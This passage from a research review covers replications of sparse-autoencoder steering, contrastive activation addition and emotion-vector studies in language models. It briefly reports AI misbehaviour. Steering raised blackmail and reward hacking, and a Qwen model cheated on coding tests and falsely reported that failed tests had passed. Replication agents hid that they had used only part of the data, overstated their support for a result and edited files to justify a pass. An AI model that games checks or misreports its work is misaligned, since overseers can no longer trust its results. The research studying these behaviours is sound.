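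A system prompt telling the model to consider safety barely lowered scores on either benchmark and protected better than steering against attacks spread over several turns. Compared with steering, it was much less effective against single harmful requests and caused more false refusals on XSTest, a second set of safe requests with phrases such as "kill a Python process".

O'Brien and colleagues found that clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy also lowered benchmark scores, in some cases by more, so the damage is not specific to refusal. These results agree with Anthropic's finding that Claude loses general ability outside a limited range of steering strengths. But O'Brien and colleagues did not compare their features with random directions of the same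 size, so some of the damage may come from any large, constant change to the activations at an early layer. They also tried steering only when a separate classifier flags a request, in an initial study, which could avoid much of the damage on ordinary questions.

### Predicting side effects

If side effects vary between features, it would help to know in advance which features are safer to use. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two properties of 300 features in each of four models. One is stability, or how similar the effect on the model's next-token predictions is from one context to another. For feature $f$, if $\delta_i$ is the change in those predictions in context $i$ and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average change over $n$ contexts, then

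$$S_f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(\delta_i, \bar{\delta}\right)\right|$$

The other property is collateral spread, which is how many features in a later layer change noticeably for a given size of effect on the output.

Duan then tried to predict both from statistics that can be computed without steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to others and how widely the feature affects the output tokens. These statistics predicted the measured values better than how often a feature fires, with an average rank correlation that was higher by 0.39 for GPT-2, 0.42 for Pythia-70M, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.19 for Gemma 2 2B.

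Selecting new features by their predicted cleanliness had mixed results. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.610 compared with 0.538) and had 13% less collateral spread. In Llama, they had 26% less collateral spread but were not significantly more stable. In Pythia, they were clearly better only on stability. In Gemma, they had 4% less collateral spread and were no more stable. The most informative statistic differed between models, so anyone using the method has to fit it again for each new model and SAE.

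These tests steered very weakly, adding a feature's direction once, at the last token, with a coefficient of 1. The Eiffel Tower experiment needed a coefficient of about 9.5 on every token in a neighbouring layer of the chat version of Llama, although it used a different SAE. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread had already weakened at a coefficient of 2. Duan did not measure written answers or benchmark scores, so it is unknown whether the method would have predicted the problems with O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature.

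### The part of the AxBench verdict that stands

Prompting is better than SAE steering at making a chat model write about a chosen concept, and none of the replies contradicts this. Even with the output-score filter, SAEs scored about half as high as prompting on Gemma 2 9B. Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison is unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their objection is reasonable as it applies to what the test shows about a model's internal workings, but it does not help someone choose a method.

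Fine-tuning also outperforms SAE steering on concepts that a user specifies in advance. SAE steering came close to LoRA only when researchers dropped the concepts whose features worked badly or chose concepts to suit the features.

The ranking of SAEs below difference-in-means is less certain. The original gap was small, and at layer 31 the unfiltered SAE score in Arad and colleagues' rerun was more than twice the original score for difference-in-means. But their rerun is the outlier: Jørgensen and Hansen's baseline was close to AxBench's, and Liu and colleagues got an unfiltered score of 0.140, compared with the original 0.151. None of these replies reports rerunning difference-in-means on the concepts it kept, so we can't tell from the published numbers which method is better when the SAE has a good feature.

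A fair test would use the same concepts for every method and report both the average score and the share of concepts for which the SAE has a usable feature. It would also include a benchmark such as MMLU, because a method could do well on AxBench while making the model worse at other tasks.

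## Replications of steering vectors made from contrasting prompts

Researchers have separately tried to replicate results from difference-in-means, one of the baselines in AxBench. The method doesn't need an SAE, so a failure can't be due to a wrong feature label or a missing feature.

### Contrastive activation addition

The best-known version is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). It works as follows:

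1. Collect questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. For short-sightedness, a question might offer one dollar now or two dollars next week.
2. Label the answers A and B at random, so that each letter marks the behaviour about half the time.
3. Run the model on each question twice, once with each letter filled in, and record the residual stream at that letter in a chosen layer.
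4. Subtract the second activation from the first and average the differences over all $N$ questions.
5. Add a multiple $\lambda$ of the result to the same layer when the model answers new prompts.

With $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for the two activations on question $i$, the vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for the behaviour and one for the letter (+1 for A and −1 for B). On the first question, answer A shows the behaviour, and the activations are $(2, 1)$ for A and $(0, -1)$ for B, which differ by $(2, 2)$. On the second, answer B shows the behaviour, and the activations are $(2, -1)$ for B and $(0, 1)$ for A, which differ by $(2, -2)$. The average difference is $v = (2, 0)$, so the letter cancels out. If answer A had shown the behaviour both times, the vector would have been $(2, 2)$, and steering would also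 have pushed the model towards the letter A.

Rimsky and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) on the chat versions of Llama 2 with behaviours such as sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. The vectors shifted average multiple-choice answers in the intended direction, even when combined with system prompts or fine-tuning, and only slightly reduced the models' general ability. They had a more limited effect on free text, and strong steering lowered its quality.

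### The first broad outside test

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied CAA to 40 datasets, most about personality traits, opinions or AI risk. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The use of Llama makes part of the study a direct replication.

The original study had reported averages, but Tan and colleagues also looked at individual questions. For each one, they took the model's raw score (logit) for the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracted the logit for the other answer, and measured this difference at seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of the best-fitting line is the question's "steerability". Suppose the difference rises steadily from −1 to 5 over this range on one question and falls steadily from 2 to −1 on a second. Their steerabilities are 2 and −1. The average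 of 0.5 looks like a modest success, even though steering had the opposite of its intended effect on the second question.

Every dataset had some questions with negative steerability, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. In several datasets, these questions made up almost half of the total. Negative steerability does not always change the model's answer, because the model may already give one option a much higher probability. Some behaviours could hardly be steered at all, even on average.

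Part of the variation came from the answer format. The vector worked better when the desired answer was B in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A in one about self-awareness. Many datasets also steered more easily towards "Yes" than "No". These biases appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the training data. Balancing removes a letter's average contribution to the vector, as in the toy example, but it cannot make the model respond equally to the vector in both formats. The biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

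The team then tested whether a vector still works when the system prompt or user message includes added instructions that encourage or discourage the behaviour. Steering usually still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well with the original prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but it was weaker on average. Transfer tended to be worse when the new instructions had already changed the model's behaviour a lot. The correlations for this pattern were weak (−0.26 and −0.46), but it is a practical problem because people mostly want steering for behaviour a model would not otherwise show.

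Datasets that were more steerable in one model tended to be more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Both models were tested with the same multiple-choice format, which could also explain some of the correlation.

### Why some behaviours steer badly

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better prompts would help. They built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects were highly variable and often pushed answers the wrong way. None was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions depending on the prompt type, so a behaviour does not have a single CAA vector that any reasonable prompt will find.

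Two geometric measurements did predict how well a behaviour could be steered. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines both in more detail, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. The thesis, made public in February 2026, extends the earlier paper and is not an independent check on it.

The first predictor is how closely the individual differences agree in direction. In the toy example, $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their average. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents none of them well.

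The second is how cleanly the vector separates the two groups of training activations. Each activation $a$ gets a position along the vector,

$$\kappa(a) = \frac{2\,(a - \mu) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two group averages. The scaling places the average positive example at +1 and the average negative example at −1. The discriminability index $d'$ then divides the distance between them by the typical spread within a group:

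$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

Here $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations of the positions in the two groups. If both are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups overlap little, while if both are 1, $d'$ is 2 and they overlap considerably.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit that explanation, but badly written or inconsistent examples would produce the same geometry even if a single direction represented the behaviour well. Tan and colleagues had also listed poor data as a possible cause.

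Later results suggest that the second predictor works on newer models. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered five of the original CAA behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Short-sightedness, corrigibility and hallucination had a maximum $d'$ of roughly 5 to 10, and steering at the best layer raised the share of answers showing the behaviour by an average of 48 percentage points. Survival instinct and sycophancy had a $d'$ of about 2, and the average gain was 20 points. Five behaviours are too few to confirm the pattern, and the gains also depend on how often the model showed each behaviour before steering.

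Methods other than CAA also give uneven results. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of the methods, DoLa, compares the predictions of early and late layers. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, extract a task such as "give the opposite word" from examples in the prompt. The original studies each used only a handful of models. On the wider set, many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. These results are not direct evidence about CAA, but they are a reason to distrust any steering result that rests on one or two models.

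### Which tokens the vector comes from

CAA records activations after the answer letter is already in place. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is the right moment to record them, using free text instead of multiple choice. They steered three open models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. An output counted as a success only if it expressed the target and remained readable. The table gives average success rates for vectors built from different texts and tokens.

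| Text the model read | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and an answer showing it | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The vectors were worst when the model was given text that plainly shows the behaviour, with no prompt. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what the text already contains.

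A test with word relations supports this. When the task was to give the opposite of a word, vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included the answer. The team also removed the component along the "about to answer" direction from the vectors averaged over prompt and answer. Gemma's success rate then fell from 0.521 to 0.305, which suggests that these vectors work partly because they contain some of the same signal.

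The scores in the table are inflated because each is the best result from a search over layers and strengths on the test questions. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparison, choosing the settings on one set of questions and testing on another. Vectors taken from the last token of the prompt still scored 0.20 to 0.29 higher than vectors averaged over the answer alone, depending on the model. Vectors from a richer prompt, with an instruction, three examples and an answer that breaks off just before the target, scored 0.25 to 0.41 higher.

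Hundia and colleagues found a similar order with different behaviours. On a scale from 0 to 1, their best free-text scores averaged about 0.95 for vectors from the last prompt token, 0.89 for vectors averaged over the response and 0.71 for vectors from the last response token. The small gap between the first two also fits the table, since their model read the prompt as well as the response. Averaging over a response is therefore not a bad method in itself, but leaving out the prompt or relying on the final token of a finished answer seems to make the vectors worse.

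### Choosing the layer and strength

Even with a good vector, a researcher must choose a layer and a strength. Trying 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 runs for each behaviour and model. Hundia and colleagues tested whether they could narrow the search using $d'$, which requires only the activations already collected to build the vector.

| Source of the vector | Gain recovered, one layer | Gain recovered, best of three layers |
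|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last response token | 33% | 90% |

The figures are medians over 15 pairs of model and behaviour, and show how much of the full search's improvement remains after trying only the layers with the highest $d'$. Testing three layers takes 15 runs instead of 110. In some pairs, this shortcut failed. For hallucination in Llama, the full search reached an accuracy of 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, but the three selected layers reached only 0.66. The test sets were small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts, so differences of a few points between layers could be noise. The method does not help choose the steering strength.

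The same geometry was much less useful for judging individual outputs. For multiple-choice questions, an output's position along the vector reliably showed whether it had the behaviour when $d'$ was high, but was close to useless for survival instinct and sycophancy. For free text, it was inconsistent even for the behaviours where it had worked on multiple choice. Since Tan and colleagues and Braun both relied on multiple choice, some of their detailed findings may also not carry over to ordinary use.

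Layer and strength are only two of the choices in a steering pipeline. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, count 14, from how to pair the examples to where to add the vector. With two options for each, there would be 16,384 possible pipelines. Two good-faith replications of the same method can easily differ in several of these choices.

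Deshpande and colleagues used steering to produce examples of toxic, sycophantic or false text, and trained safety classifiers on them. The best steered data beat data from prompting for three of four concepts, but only 41 of 136 configurations beat prompting. A study that reported only the best configuration would therefore suggest much better results than a user should expect from picking one without tuning. Stronger steering also made the outputs less varied, a problem that measures of success and fluency do not detect.

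### Anthropic's emotion vectors on Llama

These choices complicate the replication of a recent result. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reported vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vectors were computed from 205,200 short stories, each written to convey an emotion without naming it. An emotion's vector is the average activation on its stories minus the average over all emotions, with directions common in neutral text removed. The vectors were arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, and steering with them changed the model's preferences and made misbehaviour such as blackmail more frequent. Anthropic did not release the code or the stories.

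Within weeks, Junyuan Hong attempted the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, with Anthropic's Claude Code writing the software. Hong used the same numbers of emotions, topics and stories as the original and reproduced several of its findings (*Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, 2026). In nine of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion, such as a child's first steps, the vector for the intended emotion matched best. The model's preferences among 64 activities also correlated with the vectors' activation about as strongly as in Claude. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.71, compared with −0.74 in the original.

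The steering result did not replicate in Llama. When Anthropic added emotion vectors to Claude, those associated with liking an activity made the model prefer it more (a correlation of 0.85). In Llama the relationship was reversed (−0.96), and only three of 35 emotions moved preferences in the expected direction. Hong's text counts nine of 11 criteria as passed, but the table shows ten. The reversed correlation is among those ten because the criterion ignored its sign.

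Hong argues that the reversal is a real difference between the models, and that positive emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that its average preference falls. The effects on Llama were also tiny. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings, steering towards "blissful" raised Claude's preference ratings by an average of 212 points, while steering towards "content" lowered Llama's by 4.6. Hong attributes the small effect to Llama's weaker preferences, but the effect is 46 times smaller than Claude's, while the range of Llama's ratings is only 3.6 times narrower.

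A setting that Anthropic did not disclose could be responsible instead. Hong lists six details missing from Anthropic's paper, including how to calculate the ratings, which activities to steer and exactly which tokens to change. Anthropic steered at "the same middle layers", which may mean several, while Hong used one. Hong could not rule out an effect from these undisclosed settings without the original code. The choice of Llama also made success more likely, because Hong had screened several models and kept the one that did best, including on steering.

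### Stronger tests of the emotion vectors

The most thorough replication covers only how the vectors are arranged. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used a version of Gemma 2 27B with no chat training. Hollowell followed every setting Anthropic had disclosed, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories, and released the code and data. Hollowell writes that no earlier work had replicated the disclosed pipeline, but Hong had followed much of it in a report five months earlier.

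The emotion vectors should vary most along valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and second most along arousal (how intense it is). The table compares the results.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation along the first axis | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variation along the second axis | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First axis and human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second axis and human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

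Hollowell nonetheless does not count arousal as replicated, because the result depended on using all 171 emotions and reading a late layer. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. In a control, the model's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already gave a correlation of 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal. Much of the valence structure therefore comes from the words in the stories and needs no deeper representation of emotion.

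van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak valence correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the best values over all layers and two sets of stories, so they are somewhat flattering. In Gemma, the correlation peaked early and then collapsed, so reading only a layer two-thirds of the way through, as Anthropic did, could have missed it. Arousal depended on who wrote the stories. Its correlation reached 0.41 to 0.45 with stories by Gemma, but no more than 0.21 with stories by Apertus, whichever model read them.

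Neither study steered the models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changed behaviour in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. But Anthropic's method of subtracting the overall average, when applied to raw activations, did not arrange the emotions by valence in any of these models.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the safety claim. Anthropic had found that steering Claude towards desperation increased reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used Anthropic's method and stories about everyday tasks, none of which included cheating, to build a vector for a task going badly. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

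On one task, the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the vector at a quarter of the typical activation length cut this to 39%, a larger reduction than subtracting the desperation vector produced. On another task, adding the vector at the same strength raised cheating from 41% to 87%. These results support the broader idea that a state of failure or pressure contributes to cheating, although the steering figures come from two tasks and one model. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the vector was equally active in runs that cheated and runs that failed without cheating.

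As with the Eiffel Tower feature, the useful range was narrow. Half the activation length would have been the best setting if cheating were the only measure, because Qwen stopped cheating altogether. But in 13 of 20 runs at that setting, it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

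## How replications are done and published

Hong repeated part of Anthropic's emotion study within weeks of its release. Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment came out the year after Golden Gate Claude. Like most of the early replications, both appeared online rather than in a journal.

| Original result | Outside replication | Form of the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's artificial-data experiment, December 2022 | Cunningham and Smith, June 2023 | Forum post |
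| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | Nanda, 2023 | Forum post, with a summary in the original paper |
| Crosscoders for comparing models, 2024 | Kissane and colleagues, 2024 | Forum post |
| Contrastive activation addition, 2023 | Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024 | Research paper |
| Golden Gate Claude, 2024 | Louapre, 2025 | Web article |
| Emotion vectors, April 2026 | Hong, within weeks | Online report |

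The fastest replications mostly checked whether a method works on another model. Interpreting the results has often taken longer. For example, Kissane and colleagues reproduced the crosscoder pattern in 2024, but Minder and colleagues only showed in 2025 that the loss function had largely produced it.

### A small community

Many replicators know the original teams, and some later join them. Hoagy Cunningham repeated Conjecture's experiment a year before he co-wrote the paper by Templeton and colleagues. Subhash Kantamneni, who co-led the probing study that found little use for SAEs, now works at Anthropic. There he co-wrote *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from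 the description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the field's unsolved questions, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and several universities.

These ties help replicators get missing details quickly, but they also mean that outside replicators are usually connected to the original researchers. There is little sign that the ties have made researchers reluctant to criticise. Nanda, for example, contributed to both the crosscoder replication and the paper that overturned its interpretation.

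### Conferences, journals and forums

Conferences publish plenty of SAE research. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveys 138 studies, mostly from 2024 to 2026. It classifies them by dictionary type, use of the features and language task, so it doesn't show how many are replications. The survey draws on academic databases, conference proceedings and preprint servers. It does not list forums as a source, although several of the replications in the table appeared on forums.

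Research papers often include a replication as part of presenting a new method. Arad and colleagues reran AxBench to test their output-score filter, and their unfiltered baseline scored well above the original. They offered possible explanations for the discrepancy but did not investigate it, as a paper devoted to the replication might have. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a recurring event that invites researchers to retest published work, is a formal outlet for replication studies, but the forum posts in the table reached the people working on SAEs without one.

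NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, requires authors to give other researchers a reasonable way to reproduce or verify their work, but does not require them to release code. Detailed instructions, a downloadable model or access to a hosted one can be enough. On the conference's checklist, Korznikov and colleagues pointed to public code for their random-dictionary study and promised to release the trained SAEs.

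Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on its own website, where the NeurIPS standard did not apply, and posted it to a preprint server two years later, in May 2026. Hosting a version of Claude with adjustable features would be one way to meet that standard. The public Golden Gate demonstration came closest to this, but it covered only one feature and lasted a day.

Forums also carry technical criticism that may never become a paper. In 2024, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that a common way of reporting reconstruction quality hides how much damage an SAE does. The usual score compares three prediction losses:

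$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose these are 3.3, 3.8 and 11. The score is 94%, but it is that high only because zeros raise the loss so much. The SAE still raises the loss by half a point, and developers spend large amounts of computing power to lower it by that much. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate extrapolates from scaling curves, and Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find for most models. But he agreed with the general point and said he reports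 the change in loss instead.

Cammarata challenged some of the field's founding evidence in an essay arguing that neurons are already interpretable. The essay re-examines InceptionV1, an image model that had helped persuade researchers that networks rely on superposition. Cammarata attributes the model's confusing late layers to its architecture and to weak tools, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In a forum reply the following month, testingthewaters noted that outsiders cannot tell whether the neuron techniques work on laboratories' models with private architectures.

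### The GPT-2 disagreement

Public weights let other researchers check reported results. In one forum exchange, a researcher described loading a developer's released SAEs for GPT-2's residual stream and finding that they performed much worse than the developer had reported.

The developer thought the most likely cause was a simple bug, such as reading activations from the wrong layer or using different text. The other researcher had already checked that two software libraries gave the same activations, and now repeated the test on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages the developer had used for training. The SAE after the first transformer block explained 95% of the variance, but replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to 6.45. This increased the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens ($e^{3.3}$)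 to choosing among about 630 ($e^{6.45}$).

The developer then tried the other researcher's Pythia-70M SAEs and also got poor results at first. A difference in how the two programs handled the decoder bias seemed to explain this, but correcting it helped with only some of the SAEs, and the developer withdrew the explanation.

A third researcher, Logan Riggs, found why the results differed. The developer had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while the second researcher had tested them on passages of any length. Reconstruction was good up to the 128th token and got sharply worse after it. When the second researcher also limited the test to 128 tokens, the developer's results replicated.

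Both sets of numbers were therefore correct, but they applied to different uses. The SAEs worked on short passages like those they were trained on, but anyone who applied them to ordinary long documents would soon have had trouble. The researchers considered reporting results for both lengths in future. They also found that the Pythia SAEs did not deteriorate in this way, even though they were trained on passages of at most 128 tokens. The most likely reason they found was that GPT-2, unlike Pythia, learns a separate vector for each position in the text, and the GPT-2 SAEs had not been trained on the later ones.

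The exchange uncovered a separate problem with the reported reconstruction errors. Both researchers had averaged the squared error over the dimensions of the activation vector instead of adding it up, which made the errors look 768 times smaller for GPT-2 and 512 times smaller for Pythia. The developer's training loss also divided the error by the variance of the activations:

$$L = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

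If the activations and features all double in size, the left-hand term stays the same but the penalty doubles. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the same $\lambda$ would push SAEs on later layers to be sparser.

This work required both sets of SAEs and the code that tested them to be public, but it didn't require a new training run. If the weights had been private, the failure to replicate would probably have remained unexplained.

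### The Othello result nobody wrote up

Successful replications can be almost undocumented. In another forum thread, a researcher presented SAEs for OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, and measured how well each feature tracked the state of the board. When a reader asked for the materials, the researcher uploaded the model, datasets, SAEs and many saved results.

A commenter then mentioned that a group of Nanda's trainees had tried the same thing. One of the trainees confirmed that they had trained SAEs with various dictionary sizes and penalties on layer 6 of the original model and found "extremely similar results". They had not written up the results and, after seeing the post, did not think they needed to. Another participant suggested a short post listing only the differences between the two studies.

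The decision was understandable, since a second account of the same finding brings little credit. But if many teams make it, published replications give a misleading picture of how often results hold up. Let $s$ be the true share of replications that succeed, and let $p_s$ and $p_f$ be the probabilities that a team publishes a success or a failure. The share of published replications that succeed is

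$$\frac{s\,p_s}{s\,p_s + (1 - s)\,p_f}$$

If 70% of attempts to replicate a result succeed, but teams publish 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, only about 37% of the published replications will be successes. A result that most teams can reproduce would then look unreliable.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for SAE research, and the bias could instead be toward successes if teams drop failures because they suspect their own bugs. Teams may also see a second failure as redundant once the first is public. The Othello case mainly suggests that replications go unreported when they agree with an earlier result, whether that result was positive or negative. Similarly, two other replications of Conjecture's experiment, by Bricken and Shai, got only a one-line mention. Such mentions have some value, but without numbers readers cannot tell how closely the results agreed.

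Anthropic publishes small results in its *Circuits Updates*, including points that the team is unlikely to turn into a paper. Outside teams could post brief replication notes in the same way with little effort.

### Shared dictionaries, shared errors

Public resources have made SAE experiments much easier to run. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope provide trained SAEs, so a researcher can now test a claim about features without training anything. Neuronpedia provides feature descriptions and lets users steer models in a web browser, and common software libraries handle training and record activations.

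The drawback is that many studies now rely on the same few dictionaries. AxBench, the two probing studies, and the steering tests by Arad and colleagues and by Jørgensen and Hansen all used Gemma Scope. If a fault in those SAEs biases one result, it may bias the others too. Suppose the errors of any two studies have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $n$ studies carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

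independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten studies are worth fewer than two. The real correlation is unknown and will vary with the question, but counting papers clearly overstates the evidence.

Researchers have already found several shared faults, including the common random seed in Gemma Scope and the poor Neuronpedia labels in AxBench, which affect any study that reuses AxBench's concepts. Shared code also spreads faults. For example, Cunningham and Smith's first replication had the same division in the loss as Conjecture's original.

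Benchmarks can pass such faults on. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents find the right feature for a concept. All 20 tasks use the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,072 features, and the reference answers are based on Neuronpedia. An agent that finds a better feature than the reference can get extra credit for how strongly that feature fires, but a poorly chosen reference would still distort the comparison.

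Repeating a test on different SAEs is more informative than adding another study on Gemma Scope. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried their steering method on Llama Scope, it did not work well. The GPT-2 exchange shows that shared resources are still useful for finding errors, because everyone can inspect the same object.

### AI agents as replicators

Few researchers want to spend time on replication, so AI agents are obvious candidates for the work. Hong already relied on Claude Code to write the software for the emotion study. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested a system built on Claude Code that reads an interpretability project, reruns its code and checks whether the findings extend to new models or data.

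The team applied it to 30 projects. Ten were agents' attempts to replicate established papers, ten were agents' answers to open-ended questions, and ten were code repositories by human researchers. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure.

This does not mean that 90% of interpretability papers are wrong. Agents had produced two-thirds of the projects, and many failures were missing packages or programming errors. The rule was also strict, since a project had to pass every check in each of three runs. If a sound project had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a check in any one run, ten checks over three runs would produce at least one false failure 79% of the time:

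$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

In one automated replication of work on how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. A rerun gave 0.72. In another, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported a published explanation of how GPT-2 identifies the recipient in a sentence, although the components it had isolated retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion during training. This is a serious risk for automated replication, because an agent is more likely to "confirm" a result from memory if the result is well known.

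Repositories from human researchers also had problems. One lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

The system did fairly well as a checker, agreeing with human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems they had identified, plus 51 they had missed. When it could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. People needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually took less than half an hour for agents' projects and about an hour for those by human researchers. But each project had only one expert reviewer, who was also an author of the paper. In early runs, the system sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, until the team restricted its access. The examples discussed in detail concern other interpretability methods, so the study provides little evidence about how SAE results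 would fare.

In SAEScientist-Bench, the best agent separated texts about a concept from similar texts almost as well as the reference features did, scoring 92.9 compared with 98.9. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the reference features scored 57.8. The steering score measures only the increase in relevance beyond both the unsteered model and a random direction of the same size, a control that many earlier steering demonstrations lacked.

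Part of the steering gap may come from the set-up, because Tan, He and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features to keep the text readable but left the reference features at preset strengths. The agents also often misread their own measurements, which would matter more in a replication, where someone has to work out why two numbers differ. Newer models may do better on both tests.

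Bai and colleagues draw a comparison with reproducibility crises in other sciences, including psychology, and argue that reviewers who read only the paper cannot judge whether the results are true. They want researchers to submit their plan, code, data and instructions for running the code along with the report. Comparing the plan with the code can reveal that someone switched methods to get a better result without reporting it. Plascencia defined success and failure in advance, which is a similar safeguard.

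### How the original laboratories responded

Anthropic has become more open with its methods than with its models. It still withholds the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code and trained versions of their method for popular open models. In October 2026, Anthropic did the same for a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, and added a demonstration on Neuronpedia. The tool built partly on an improvement that someone outside the company had posted on the forum LessWrong. Outsiders can now use these methods on open models, but they cannot reproduce the findings about Claude, such as the internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested.

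Anthropic has also qualified its early claims about steering. Its 2024 follow-up found off-target effects, and in a May 2026 note it reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. On this view, only some features steer well, which is consistent with Arad and colleagues' results. Anthropic has continued its SAE research, and in June it published a fellows' project on a new variant, which described SAEs as "a valuable tool".

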